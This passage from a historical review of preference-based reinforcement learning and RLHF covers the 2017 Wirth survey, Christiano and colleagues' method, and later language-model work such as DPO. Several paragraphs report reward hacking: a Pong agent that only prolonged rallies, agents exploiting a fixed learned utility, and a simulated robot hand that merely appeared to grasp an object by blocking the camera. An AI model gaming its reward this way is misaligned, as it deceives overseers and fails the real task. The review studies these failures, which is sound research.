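| Integrated piecewise | p = average of the ridge model over all thresholds | Akrour and colleagues, 2013 and 2014 | 2.57 | 0.08 | 0 |

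(The survey prints the 0/1 likelihood with the inequality reversed. The version here follows Wirth and colleagues' 2016 paper.)

The choice of loss matters when a utility can't satisfy every preference by a wide margin. Suppose the expert has given two answers. Utility A produces differences of 3 and −0.5, so it contradicts the second answer. Utility B produces 0.5 for both and agrees with both answers. A has the lower total loss under inverse reinforcement learning (−2 against −1), because that loss keeps falling as the difference on the first answer grows. B has the lower loss under the ranking SVM (1.0 against 1.5) and, narrowly, under the sigmoid (0.95 against 1.02), because those losses fall little, if at all, once a difference is large enough.

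At the other extreme, the 0/1 likelihood rejects A completely because of one disagreement, even if the expert's answer was a mistake.

The title of the survey's table refers to linear utilities, which are weighted sums of features, but Christiano and colleagues' utility is a neural network. The sigmoid works for both because it depends only on the difference in scores. The Darmstadt group had already used a sigmoid in its combined likelihood of 2016.

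Wirth and colleagues cautioned that it is generally unclear how any of the seven losses relates to the quality of the resulting policy. A loss measures only how well the utility fits the comparisons, while the policy also depends on how the environment responds.

### Runs that start in different places

In almost all the algorithms, the runs being compared started in the same state. Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between runs that started in different states.

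Suppose a typical run is worth 2 to the expert from one starting state and 8 from another. The robot achieves 3 from the first state and 7 from the second. The expert, comparing the results, prefers the second run, although the robot did better than usual in the first and worse than usual in the second. The algorithm can't tell whether the preference is due to the robot's behaviour or its starting state. Wirth and colleagues suggested judging each run relative to the typical value for its starting state, which would give +1 and −1 here.

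Wirth and Fürnkranz's 2013 definitions obscured the problem by assuming a single starting state. Where there are several, they suggested adding an artificial starting state from which the agent moves by chance to one of the real ones. This satisfies the definition, but the expert may still be judging the chance move.

Wirth and colleagues show that action and state preferences are formally special cases of preferences between runs, with each run one step long, but the same limitation undermines this reduction for state preferences. The one-step runs for two states begin in different places, and according to the survey, no algorithm can handle such comparisons. Chess programs could learn from comparisons between positions because the annotators had already judged each position's long-term prospects.

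The statement was already out of date when it appeared. Christiano and colleagues had reported that their short clips generally began in different states and that their algorithm still worked. Giving each step a reward allows this if people judge what they see in a clip, because the sum of the rewards can include a low one for a bad starting position. It works less well if people make allowances for a difficult start.

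In RLHF for language models, the prompt is the starting state and an answer is a run that adds one piece of text at a time. People comparing two answers to the same prompt avoid the problem because the starting state is the same, but a developer comparing scores across prompts still faces it. If two answers to the same prompt score 3 and 1, adding 100 to both leaves the difference at 2 and doesn't change the predicted preference. Comparisons within prompts therefore can't establish whether a good answer to one question deserves a higher score than a good answer to another.

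The restriction also appears in later theoretical work. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes a single initial state, although its analysis extends to a fixed distribution of initial states.

### When to ask the expert

An algorithm has to explore both its environment and the expert's preferences. A run can teach it about the environment even if nobody judges it, and runs usually cost less than judgements. Wirth and colleagues complained that many algorithms ignored this difference in cost. They distinguished three ways to schedule the questions:

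- **Exhaustive** methods have the expert compare every possible pair of runs, which takes a great many judgements.
- **Greedy** methods search for the best possible next run before asking anything. This saves judgements, but early in training the robot may spend many runs pursuing a utility that one more answer would have corrected.
- **Interleaved** methods stop the search early and ask, sometimes after a single round of policy improvement. A designer can then set the ratio of runs to questions.

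In a few methods, the expert also guides exploration. Zucker and colleagues, who worked on robots that walk over rough ground, let the expert pick any state the planner had visited and add preferences about it.

Wirth and colleagues judged that deliberately looking for informative runs, as APRIL did, usually works better when there are few dimensions but does not scale well. Wirth's thesis therefore used randomness in the policy instead. However, the evidence was limited because nobody had compared all the proposed criteria for choosing questions, and Wilson and colleagues had compared only their own two.

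### Practical tasks and real people

Wirth and colleagues wrote that learning an optimal policy typically takes 5 to 40 preferences on small standard problems such as the mountain car. They described three more practical applications in detail.

Kupcsik and colleagues had a robot arm with a three-fingered hand pass a bottle to people who were sitting, walking or running. The recipient said which handover was more comfortable and could also rate it from 1 to 10. Averaged over five trials, performance levelled off after about 80 policy updates. According to the survey, neither the number of preferences this took nor how far the result was from the best possible one could be determined.

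Jain and colleagues tested robot arms on 35 simulated household tasks, such as moving a glass of water past a laptop. The user picked the best of five proposed movements or supplied a better one. To check the learned utility, an expert scored 2,100 movements from 1 to 5. After 20 rounds of feedback, agreement between the utility's ranking and the expert's ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 for the top choice, depending on the type of task, where 1 is perfect.

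The third application was the Darmstadt chess program, whose best results took 2.12 million preferences.

Wirth and colleagues didn't count how many studies used human judgements. About a third of the 15 entries clearly used them: the handover, the household tasks, the chess annotations, INRIA's physical robots, and the work of Christiano and colleagues, who paid contractors to compare clips. The figure of 5 to 40 preferences therefore comes mostly from simulated experts and is weak evidence of how many answers a person would have to give.

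### What the authors considered unsolved

The survey ends with a long list of open problems:

| Problem | Situation in 2017 | Suggested direction |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that nobody can rank | Utilities force all runs into one order; only the racing method allows for such pairs, by treating them as equal | Utilities with several dimensions, and a choice of policies with different trade-offs |
| Exploring preferences | No principled way to combine this with exploring the environment | A joint strategy that saves both runs and judgements |
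| Complicated utilities | Methods based on similarity to stored examples don't scale; deep networks need many preferences | Scale up the first, or make the second work with less data |
| Several kinds of feedback | No principled way to combine them | Start from demonstrations and refine with comparisons |
| Avoiding disasters | No method limits how bad the worst run can be | Give preferences about risky runs more weight |
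| Different starting states | No known method | Judge a run relative to its starting state |
| Number of runs | Most methods need many and can't reuse old ones | Reuse runs, or learn a model of the environment |
| Simple tasks | Policies seldom work directly from sensor data | Adopt recent advances in deep reinforcement learning |
| Comparing methods | Researchers modify the test problems, so results rarely match up | A common evaluation framework |

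Wirth and colleagues thought the most serious difficulty was the complexity of the learning problem. Their methods needed either a large number of preferences or a small set of well-chosen features. Collecting preferences takes human labour, and choosing features takes expert knowledge, which the approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

The workshop's organisers had asked for shared benchmarks in 2013, but in 2017 the field still lacked an evaluation framework, which made a satisfactory comparison of the algorithms impossible.

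The list also shows how far the field was from solving the problems that had motivated it. The researchers had argued that no finite penalty is right for a patient's death, but none of their methods could guarantee that a disaster would be avoided. They had also argued that designers often don't know the right trade-off between goals. An expert's comparisons help with this, but when the expert can't make them, a method that learns a single utility still has to settle on one trade-off.

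The survey discusses reward hacking only as a problem with hand-written rewards. It warns that a planner may exploit small errors in its model of the environment, and that errors in a learned utility can harm the policy, but it doesn't list the possibility that an agent might exploit errors in the learned utility. Christiano and colleagues had already seen this risk, and reported that collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent it.

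The list also omits human error, although ρ allows for it in the definition and Wirth, in his thesis of the same year, considered it the most substantial problem with human preferences.

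## The 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind authors: what it took over and what it changed

Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown of OpenAI and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind published their paper in June 2017, while the survey was still under review. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent the policy, had recently succeeded at Atari games and Go, where the score or the result provides a clear reward. The six authors wanted to use it for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write a reward for it. They also wanted non-experts to be able to train the agent with little feedback.

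The INRIA group had pursued these aims since 2011. The 2017 paper added the requirement that the method work on large problems. A deep reinforcement learning agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person can watch.

### What the authors acknowledged

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach as" the INRIA papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting feedback "closely follows" the 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues. They said their "key contribution is to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning".

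Their reference list includes eight works from Darmstadt, Marburg and INRIA:

- INRIA's first method (2011), APRIL (2012) and Programming by Feedback (2014);
- the longer paper on preference-based policy iteration by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012);
- Wirth and Fürnkranz's preliminary survey (2013) and the Darmstadt method that gives every state its own reward (2016);
- the two papers on robot learning from numerical ratings by Peters's group in Darmstadt (2014 and 2015).

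The list leaves out the racing method, EPMC and the chess studies. Christiano and colleagues cited the 2012 German paper only as an example of research on the general problem, and their algorithm has little in common with it. They followed the basic approach of two INRIA papers, both of which describe methods that fit a score to the expert's answers.

The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers initially described INRIA's learned utility as linear in "hand-coded features". This is accurate for some of the 2014 experiments, such as the pendulum, but not for APRIL, which formed clusters from the robot's own sensor readings. In the conference version, they dropped the description and wrote only that their own tasks were much more complex.

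### Where the short clips came from

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had proposed short clips partly in response to INRIA's 2011 method. They objected that the method required an expert to watch runs long enough to show how a policy divides its time, and argued that short clips would be easier for people to judge.

Their algorithm doesn't learn a reward. It assumes that the expert has a target policy θ\* in mind and prefers whichever clip is closer to what that policy would have done from the same starting state:

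$$\Pr(\xi_i \succ \xi_j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_j,\theta^*) - d(\xi_i,\theta^*)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here ξᵢ and ξⱼ are the clips, and d is the expected distance between a clip and the target policy's behaviour, summed over all states and actions. If the distances are 3 and 4 and σ is 1, the expert picks the closer clip 84% of the time. The algorithm calculates how probable each possible target policy is from the expert's answers. It then samples many policies according to these probabilities and uses the most probable one.

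This method is Bayesian, like INRIA's from 2014, but the uncertainty is about which policy is best instead of the expert's utility. One of its two rules for choosing questions draws two policies from the sample and runs both from the same state. If the clips differ enough, the expert compares them.

Under this model, a clip of a robot passing an obstacle on the left counts as poor if the target policy would pass it on the right, even if both routes work equally well. The method also needs a sensible measure of distance between states, which Wirth and colleagues considered hard to define in many tasks. Because the simulated expert answered according to the same formula, the experiments couldn't show whether people judge clips this way.

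Christiano and colleagues still compared pairs of clips, but learned a reward from the comparisons. They also let the two clips start in different states, because it is hard to set a complex simulator to an arbitrary state.

### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a deep reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy using rewards from the learned utility.
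2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person compares them.
3. Another program fits the learned utility, a neural network, to the person's answers.

The person can choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The program counts a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards "can't tell" answers. The German researchers had made the same distinction in 2012, between equally good runs and incomparable ones. But here people mostly answer "can't tell" because they don't understand a clip, not because goals conflict.

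People compare clips often at the start of training and less often later. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons use clips from an untrained policy. Later, the rate of comparisons roughly halves each time the agent's training time doubles.

To fit the network, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry rule, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It has the same form as the Luce-Shepard rule that INRIA had considered in 2014. The network r̂ gives a reward to every step, and the score of a clip σ is the sum of its rewards:

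$$\hat{P}(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here o is what the agent observes and a is its action. Suppose the rewards in the first clip add up to 2 and those in the second to 0.5. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is e² / (e² + e^0.5) = 7.39 / 9.04, or about 82%. If the person does prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20. If the person prefers the second clip, the loss is 1.70, and training adjusts the network to narrow or reverse the gap between the two sums.

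The full algorithm also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the prediction in the example to 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.05, or about 79%. The assumption matters more when the gap is large. With a gap of 10, one wrong click would produce a loss of about 10 without the assumption, but with it the loss can't exceed about 3.

### What changed from the earlier methods

The table compares the 2017 method with the three earlier ones closest to it. The numbers of answers come from different tasks.

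| | INRIA, 2012 and 2014 | Oregon, 2012 | Darmstadt, 2016 | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm learns | A linear score for a whole run | A target policy | A linear reward for each state | A neural network that rewards each step |
| Input | Clusters of sensor readings or chosen features | Chosen features | Similarity to stored states | Simulator readings or screen images |
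| What the expert compares | Whole runs | Clips from the same state | Whole runs | Clips from different states |
| Who answers | Mostly simulated experts | Simulated expert | Simulated expert | Contractors, the authors and simulated experts |
| Answers per task | 2 to 30 | 15 to 50 with chosen questions | 15 to 40 | 700 to 5,500 from people |
| How the policy improves | Evolution strategy or standard reinforcement learning | Sampling of likely policies | Small policy updates | Deep reinforcement learning |

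For Atari games, the network receives four consecutive screen images of 84 × 84 pixels and has to learn which features matter. INRIA's method would produce far too many clusters with inputs this large.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that they had collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as INRIA but used less than ten times as much human time, because clips are much shorter than whole runs. The estimate can only be rough, since programs had answered most of INRIA's questions.

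They also calculated that 5,000 answers take about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari game cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would save little money. The INRIA group, by contrast, had started by assuming that the expert's time was by far the scarcest resource.

Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback* that several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips were still too many for real-world problems.

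### Simulated robots and Atari games

In their first experiments, Christiano and colleagues used tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. They also removed indirect clues to the reward. Standard simulators often end a run when the robot falls over, which shows the agent that falling matters, so the researchers turned off these early endings. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score.

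On eight simulated robot tasks, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 answers. With 1,400 answers from a simulated expert, it slightly outperformed training on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned utility gives the agent more guidance along the way, because it assigns positive rewards to behaviour that usually leads to high rewards later.

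On most tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to just as useful. They were more useful for Ant, a four-legged robot, because the contractors had been asked to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

The contractors had detailed instructions. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and use its height to break ties. These comparisons therefore show that people can communicate a known goal through their choices, but not that the method can discover what they want when nobody has written it down. Each result from human feedback comes from a single run, and one of the authors answered the questions for two of the eight tasks.

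The seven Atari games were harder. Contractors played each game for five minutes before judging about 5,500 pairs of clips.

| Game | Result, compared with reinforcement learning on the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 simulated answers |
| Seaquest | Close with simulated answers, but slower to learn |
| Qbert | Close with simulated answers; with human answers, the agent never passed the first level |
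| Space Invaders, Breakout | Large improvement with simulated answers, but never equal |
| Enduro | Better with human answers |

In most games, human answers were about as useful as simulated ones or slightly less so. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that moves at random seldom overtakes another car, so it rarely earns a reward, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, short clips can be confusing, and the contractors may not have understood them.

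The instructions also helped with the problem of different starting states. Contractors had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left, and judge only what happened in the clip.

### Teaching a robot to do backflips

The authors then taught agents three behaviours for which the simulators had no reward, making the comparisons themselves. Hopper learned repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, and a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800. In Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

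According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. At 1.5 seconds per clip, the person watched about 45 minutes of video, or about 1% of the simulated experience.

Christiano and colleagues had written that it was unclear how to design a reward for such behaviour by hand. But OpenAI also published a hand-written reward for the backflip, a one-line formula based on the robot's rotation, height and movement. It took two hours to write and it worked, though the flip was less elegant. A reward could therefore be written by hand, but the experiment shows that comparisons can be quicker and give a better result. The evidence for the three behaviours consists of videos, because there was no score to measure them by.

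### Choosing questions: a test of APRIL's idea?

APRIL's main contribution was its method of choosing what to show the expert. Christiano and colleagues used a much simpler rule. They trained three networks, each on a different random sample of the answers. They then generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and selected those on which the networks' predictions differed most. They noted that Peters's group had used a similar approach in 2014.

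Suppose the networks give the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning in one pair, and a 60%, 50% and 40% chance in another. The program selects the first pair. But if both of its clips show a robot lying on its back, the answer would be of little use to the agent. APRIL's criterion, the expected utility of selection, would give such a pair a low value because neither clip is likely to be good.

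To test the rule, the researchers also trained agents on pairs chosen at random, which gave better results on some tasks. This shows only that disagreement between three networks is an unreliable guide. It does not test APRIL's criterion, which APRIL had compared with random choice only on artificial points, not on a task where an agent had to learn a policy. Christiano and colleagues called their own rule "a crude approximation" and wrote that a program should ideally estimate the value of each answer, citing APRIL for this.

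Akrour made a similar criticism in 2024, calling the rule possibly "over explorative" and listing it among the concessions that made it possible to use deep networks. Another concession was that the program picks its questions from runs the agent has already made, whereas APRIL searched for a policy whose run would be worth showing. If the agent's recent runs are all similar, no selection rule can find an informative pair among them.

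The 2017 results neither confirm nor refute APRIL's claim that a couple of dozen comparisons can be enough, because Christiano and colleagues never tried fewer than 350. Their robot tasks included a simple pendulum, for which INRIA's 2014 method had needed two answers, but that method started with a description of the pendulum that made the task easy.

### Clips, single images and numerical scores

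Other tests supported using clips and keeping them short. When the simulated expert compared single moments of the robot tasks instead of clips, the agent needed far more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per second of video. People needed some time to understand a scene however short the clip was, so the researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which answering time grew in proportion to length.

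They also replaced the comparisons with exact numerical scores that a program gave each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the scores varied so widely that the network struggled to predict them. In the Atari games, where the researchers reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither type of feedback was consistently better. Fürnkranz and colleagues had found in 2012 that comparisons can be useful even when rewards are available, and the robot result extends this finding to neural networks.

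### What happens when the comparisons stop

The method failed most clearly when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies.

The early comparisons had covered only the clumsy play of an untrained agent. As the agent improved, it reached situations that nobody had judged, and the network had to predict their rewards. Leike and colleagues explained that these predictions can be too high, and the agent then learns to seek out those situations. They called this reward hacking, a term Wirth and colleagues used when discussing hand-written rewards. A person who regularly makes new comparisons sees the strange behaviour and can mark it down.

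Wirth's experiments with EPMC had already suggested that comparing new runs is better than asking more questions about old ones. The Pong result is more serious because it shows that further training on a fixed utility can make the behaviour worse.

New comparisons don't help if the person is consistently wrong. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. INRIA's models of random error could not have solved this problem, because the person would make the same mistake every time.

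### An old method at scale, or a new one?

The 2017 paper can be read as making an existing method work on larger problems. The authors' own account supports this reading, and nearly every part of the algorithm had a precedent. The INRIA group had fitted a utility to comparisons and trained a policy on it, Wilson and colleagues had used clips, and the Darmstadt group had learned a reward for each step. The 2017 method is also next to the Darmstadt method of 2016 in the survey's classification.

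The 2017 paper's method is arguably new because of what its parts could do together. No earlier system in the table learned a utility from raw images or relied on paid non-experts for thousands of answers. The method also dropped the careful search for informative runs, which had been central to INRIA's work.

The first reading fits the algorithm better, but the change in scale also altered the problem. INRIA had designed its methods for one person with limited patience. Christiano and colleagues could spread the questions over several contractors, because it hardly matters who decides whether a car has overtaken another. The choice of person does matter when people want different things, and Akrour objected that dividing the answers among several users defeats the purpose of personalisation. In 2024 Akrour was working on crop management, where a farmer has to weigh yield against water and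 fertiliser, and thought 500 comparisons were probably too many to ask for.

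## What later laboratory papers cited, 2018 to 2026

Christiano and colleagues cited eight works from Darmstadt, Marburg and INRIA, and two laboratory papers from 2018 also cited the groups' work directly. OpenAI began applying the method to language models in 2019, but the main papers in which OpenAI and Anthropic then developed RLHF for these models cite none of the groups' work. Some researchers who later questioned the use of a separate reward model, or of a single score, returned to the groups' work.

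### Two papers of 2018

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined comparisons with demonstrations because they saw two weaknesses in using comparisons alone. An agent that explores at random produces similar clips, so the person has little to choose between. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour of the person's time. Their agent therefore began by imitating an expert player and then improved through reinforcement learning on a learned utility.

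The researchers, from DeepMind and OpenAI, tried this on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 comparisons per game, most of them from a simulated expert. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, comparisons without demonstrations led to no progress. Human contractors gave clearly worse results than the simulated expert in three games and better results in only one, so the simulated results were again somewhat too favorable.

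Ibarz and colleagues cited the 2017 survey for the field in general. Their examples included APRIL, the 2013 preliminary survey, the 2016 Darmstadt method and the 2015 paper by Peters's group on robot ratings. They called the work of Christiano and colleagues the "direct predecessor" of their own.

The 2017 survey also suggested starting from demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons, as Ibarz and colleagues did a year later. They may have taken the idea from the survey, but they did not cite the survey for it, and other researchers were already combining demonstrations with deep reinforcement learning. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo, for example, began by learning from human games.

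They moved even further from APRIL in how they chose questions. They tested the 2017 rule, which selects the clips on which several networks disagree, and found that it was no better than random choice and slowed down training. They therefore picked clips at random, although they still thought a program should ideally choose by uncertainty.

They also trained new agents on a finished utility without collecting more comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, these agents exploited flaws in the learned utility, which kept rising while their game scores collapsed. Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in Pong. Here the utility came from a successful run, so the failure was not due to comparisons that covered only clumsy early play.

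The second paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), is a research plan that proposed to separate learning what a user wants from learning how to achieve it. It listed ways users can communicate their intentions, including demonstrations, scores and preferences over trajectories. For trajectory preferences, it cited APRIL, Programming by Feedback, the longer German paper of 2012 and the 2017 survey. For versions with deep neural networks, it cited Christiano and colleagues and a paper on machine translation.

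Leike and colleagues' plan depends on the assumption that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it, which they introduced as an intuition. The INRIA group had started from much the same premise in 2011. The methods from Darmstadt, Paderborn and INRIA all relied on an expert who could recognise good behaviour, but Leike and colleagues also wanted to train agents on tasks that people can't judge unaided. They proposed that agents trained on simpler tasks help the user evaluate the next agent, and so on.

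### From games to language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that continues a given text. People saw four possible continuations and picked the best. A neural network learned to score continuations from these choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model on the score, with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

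$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the given text, y the continuation, r the learned utility, ρ the original model and π the model in training. If β is 0.1 and the model in training is 20 times as likely as the original to write y, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. The penalty keeps the model's text coherent and close to the kind that people have judged.

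With 5,000 choices, the model learned to write more cheerful or more descriptive prose, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% to 88% of the time. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 choices the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. People still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that people were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The learned utility had picked up a consistent human error, as in the case of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

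They mentioned "a long history" of learning such scores from people but cited none of the early work. Their examples began with Christiano and colleagues in 2017.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, improved the judgements by training the labellers carefully, and released 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their smaller model, trained on human feedback, to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. But when the researchers trained a model too heavily on an earlier version of the utility, its summaries got worse, and the utility's ratings eventually ran opposite to people's preferences.

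They traced their reward model to research on learning to rank, such as Thorsten Joachims's 2002 work on search engines. They described the 2017 and 2018 papers on simulated environments only as "a related line of research".

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used reinforcement learning from human preferences to produce InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow written requests. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the language model's answers, four to nine at a time. The program split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

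Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF was "originally developed for training simple robots" in simulation and for Atari games, and cited papers by Christiano and colleagues and by Ibarz and colleagues. INRIA's work with physical robots was about eight years old when they wrote this.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described Anthropic's version in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected fresh comparisons and retrained their models about once a week. They called their learned utility function a "preference model", although it scores each answer.

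Bai and colleagues had labellers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A score trained mainly on one goal did much worse than chance on the other, so they trained a single score on a mixture of both. They believed that nobody had studied this particular conflict. Fürnkranz and colleagues had faced the general problem of conflicting goals in their 2012 cancer study and left such cases incomparable, whereas a single score fixes a trade-off between the goals.

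The table shows what each of the six papers cited:

| Paper | Works of the three groups | What for | Use of Christiano and colleagues (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | APRIL; preliminary survey (2013); robot ratings (2015); Darmstadt method (2016); survey (2017) | Earlier reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings | Direct predecessor |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Longer German paper (2012); APRIL; Programming by Feedback; survey (2017) | Preferences over trajectories as a form of feedback | Example with deep neural networks |
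| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | None | – | Source of the method of asking people to choose |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | None | – | Related work in simulated environments |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | None | – | Origin of RLHF |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | None | – | Not cited |

Papers in this line of work therefore stopped citing the earlier research directly between November 2018 and September 2019. After that, they cited the 2017 paper in place of everything before it, and by 2022 a paper might not cite even that one.

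### What a missing citation can show

A citation shows that at least one author knew of a work and thought it worth mentioning, but authors may also leave out work they know. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the Anthropic paper that omits it. Amodei and Geoffrey Irving helped write the Atari paper, which cites APRIL and the surveys, and ten months later they co-wrote the first language-model paper, which cites none of those works.

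The change of subject is a more likely explanation. Ziegler and colleagues wrote for researchers who work on language, and most of their review covers reinforcement learning for translation, summaries and dialogue. Later authors cited the nearest relevant work, as researchers usually do. The citations still lead back to INRIA, because Bai and colleagues cite Stiennon and colleagues, who cite Christiano and colleagues, who cite work from INRIA.

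Similar methods are also weak evidence of influence. INRIA's 2011 algorithm used a ranking support vector machine, which came from the same learning-to-rank research that Stiennon and colleagues credited. The resemblance could be due entirely to this shared source.

The penalty Ziegler and colleagues used for moving away from the original model resembles the limit on policy changes in the 2016 Darmstadt method. But they took it from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to generate music and dialogue.

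The language-model papers are also closer to INRIA's first two algorithms than to Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper in how they assign reward. Christiano and colleagues gave every step a reward, while Stiennon and colleagues gave one score to a complete summary, which is a return-based utility in the 2017 survey's terms. Nothing suggests that Stiennon and colleagues took this from INRIA. People judged each summary as a whole, so a single score was the obvious choice.

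Ziegler and colleagues also learned from experience why comparisons are useful. They had first asked people to rate texts from 1 to 10, but two good labellers often used the scale differently, it was hard to tell how well a labeller was working, and people's standards shifted as the model changed. This experience supports the three groups' largely untested premise that comparing is easier than scoring, though it does not come from a controlled experiment.

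Counting citations by university would also be misleading. All three of OpenAI's language-model papers cite *Better rewards yield better summaries* (2019), in which Florian Böhm and colleagues learned a reward from numerical ratings. Several of them worked at TU Darmstadt, but in Iryna Gurevych's language-technology group, not Fürnkranz's or Peters's.

### Training on comparisons without a separate reward model

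In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published *Direct Preference Optimization*, which removes the separate reward model. Their starting point is a formula that Ziegler and colleagues had also used. For a given score r and penalty weight β, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The policy update in the Darmstadt method of 2016 has the same form.

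Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for r. Any policy is the best one for some score, and that score can be read off from the policy's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when people compare two answers to the same prompt. Putting the difference in scores into the Bradley-Terry rule gives

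$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\rho(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\rho(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the first answer and halved that of the second, and β is 0.5. Then d = 0.5 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5), or about 0.69, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is two in three. If the person did prefer it, training pushes the two probabilities further apart. The program adjusts the language model directly and doesn't have to generate new text during training.

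Direct Preference Optimization still assumes that every answer has a score, and its subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". A single score can't represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Rafailov and colleagues described preference-based reinforcement learning as learning from preferences that an unknown scoring function generates. They cited the 2014 racing paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, from one of the three groups, for this. The paper is a poor example, because its racing method assumes no scoring function.

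They added that the field's algorithms generally estimate the hidden score first and then optimise it. This is true of most methods in the 2017 survey, but the racing method had already skipped the first step. The Stanford method was still new, because it can train a large neural network on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas the racing method needed new comparisons for every generation of policies.

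### Preferences without a single score

Two DeepMind papers from 2023 dropped the assumption that a Bradley-Terry score explains people's choices. In one of the two, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues worked directly with the probability that one answer beats another. They were worried about answers that always win, because the Bradley-Terry rule then implies an infinite gap in scores. Training keeps pushing the losing answer's probability towards zero, however large the penalty for moving away from the original model.

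Their alternative rewards an answer for its average win rate against answers from a fixed policy, minus the usual penalty. In training, this becomes a squared error with a finite target:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\rho(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\rho(y_2 \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here y₁ is the preferred answer and τ is the weight of the penalty. If τ is 0.5, the target is 1, so training stops once the odds of the preferred answer against the other have grown by a factor of e (about 2.7).

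Like the Borda count, this method always produces a ranking, even when preferences form a cycle, but the ranking depends on which alternatives the fixed policy generates for comparison.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, by Rémi Munos and colleagues, avoids choosing a fixed set of rivals. A preference model reads two answers together and predicts which one people would prefer. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats:

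$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

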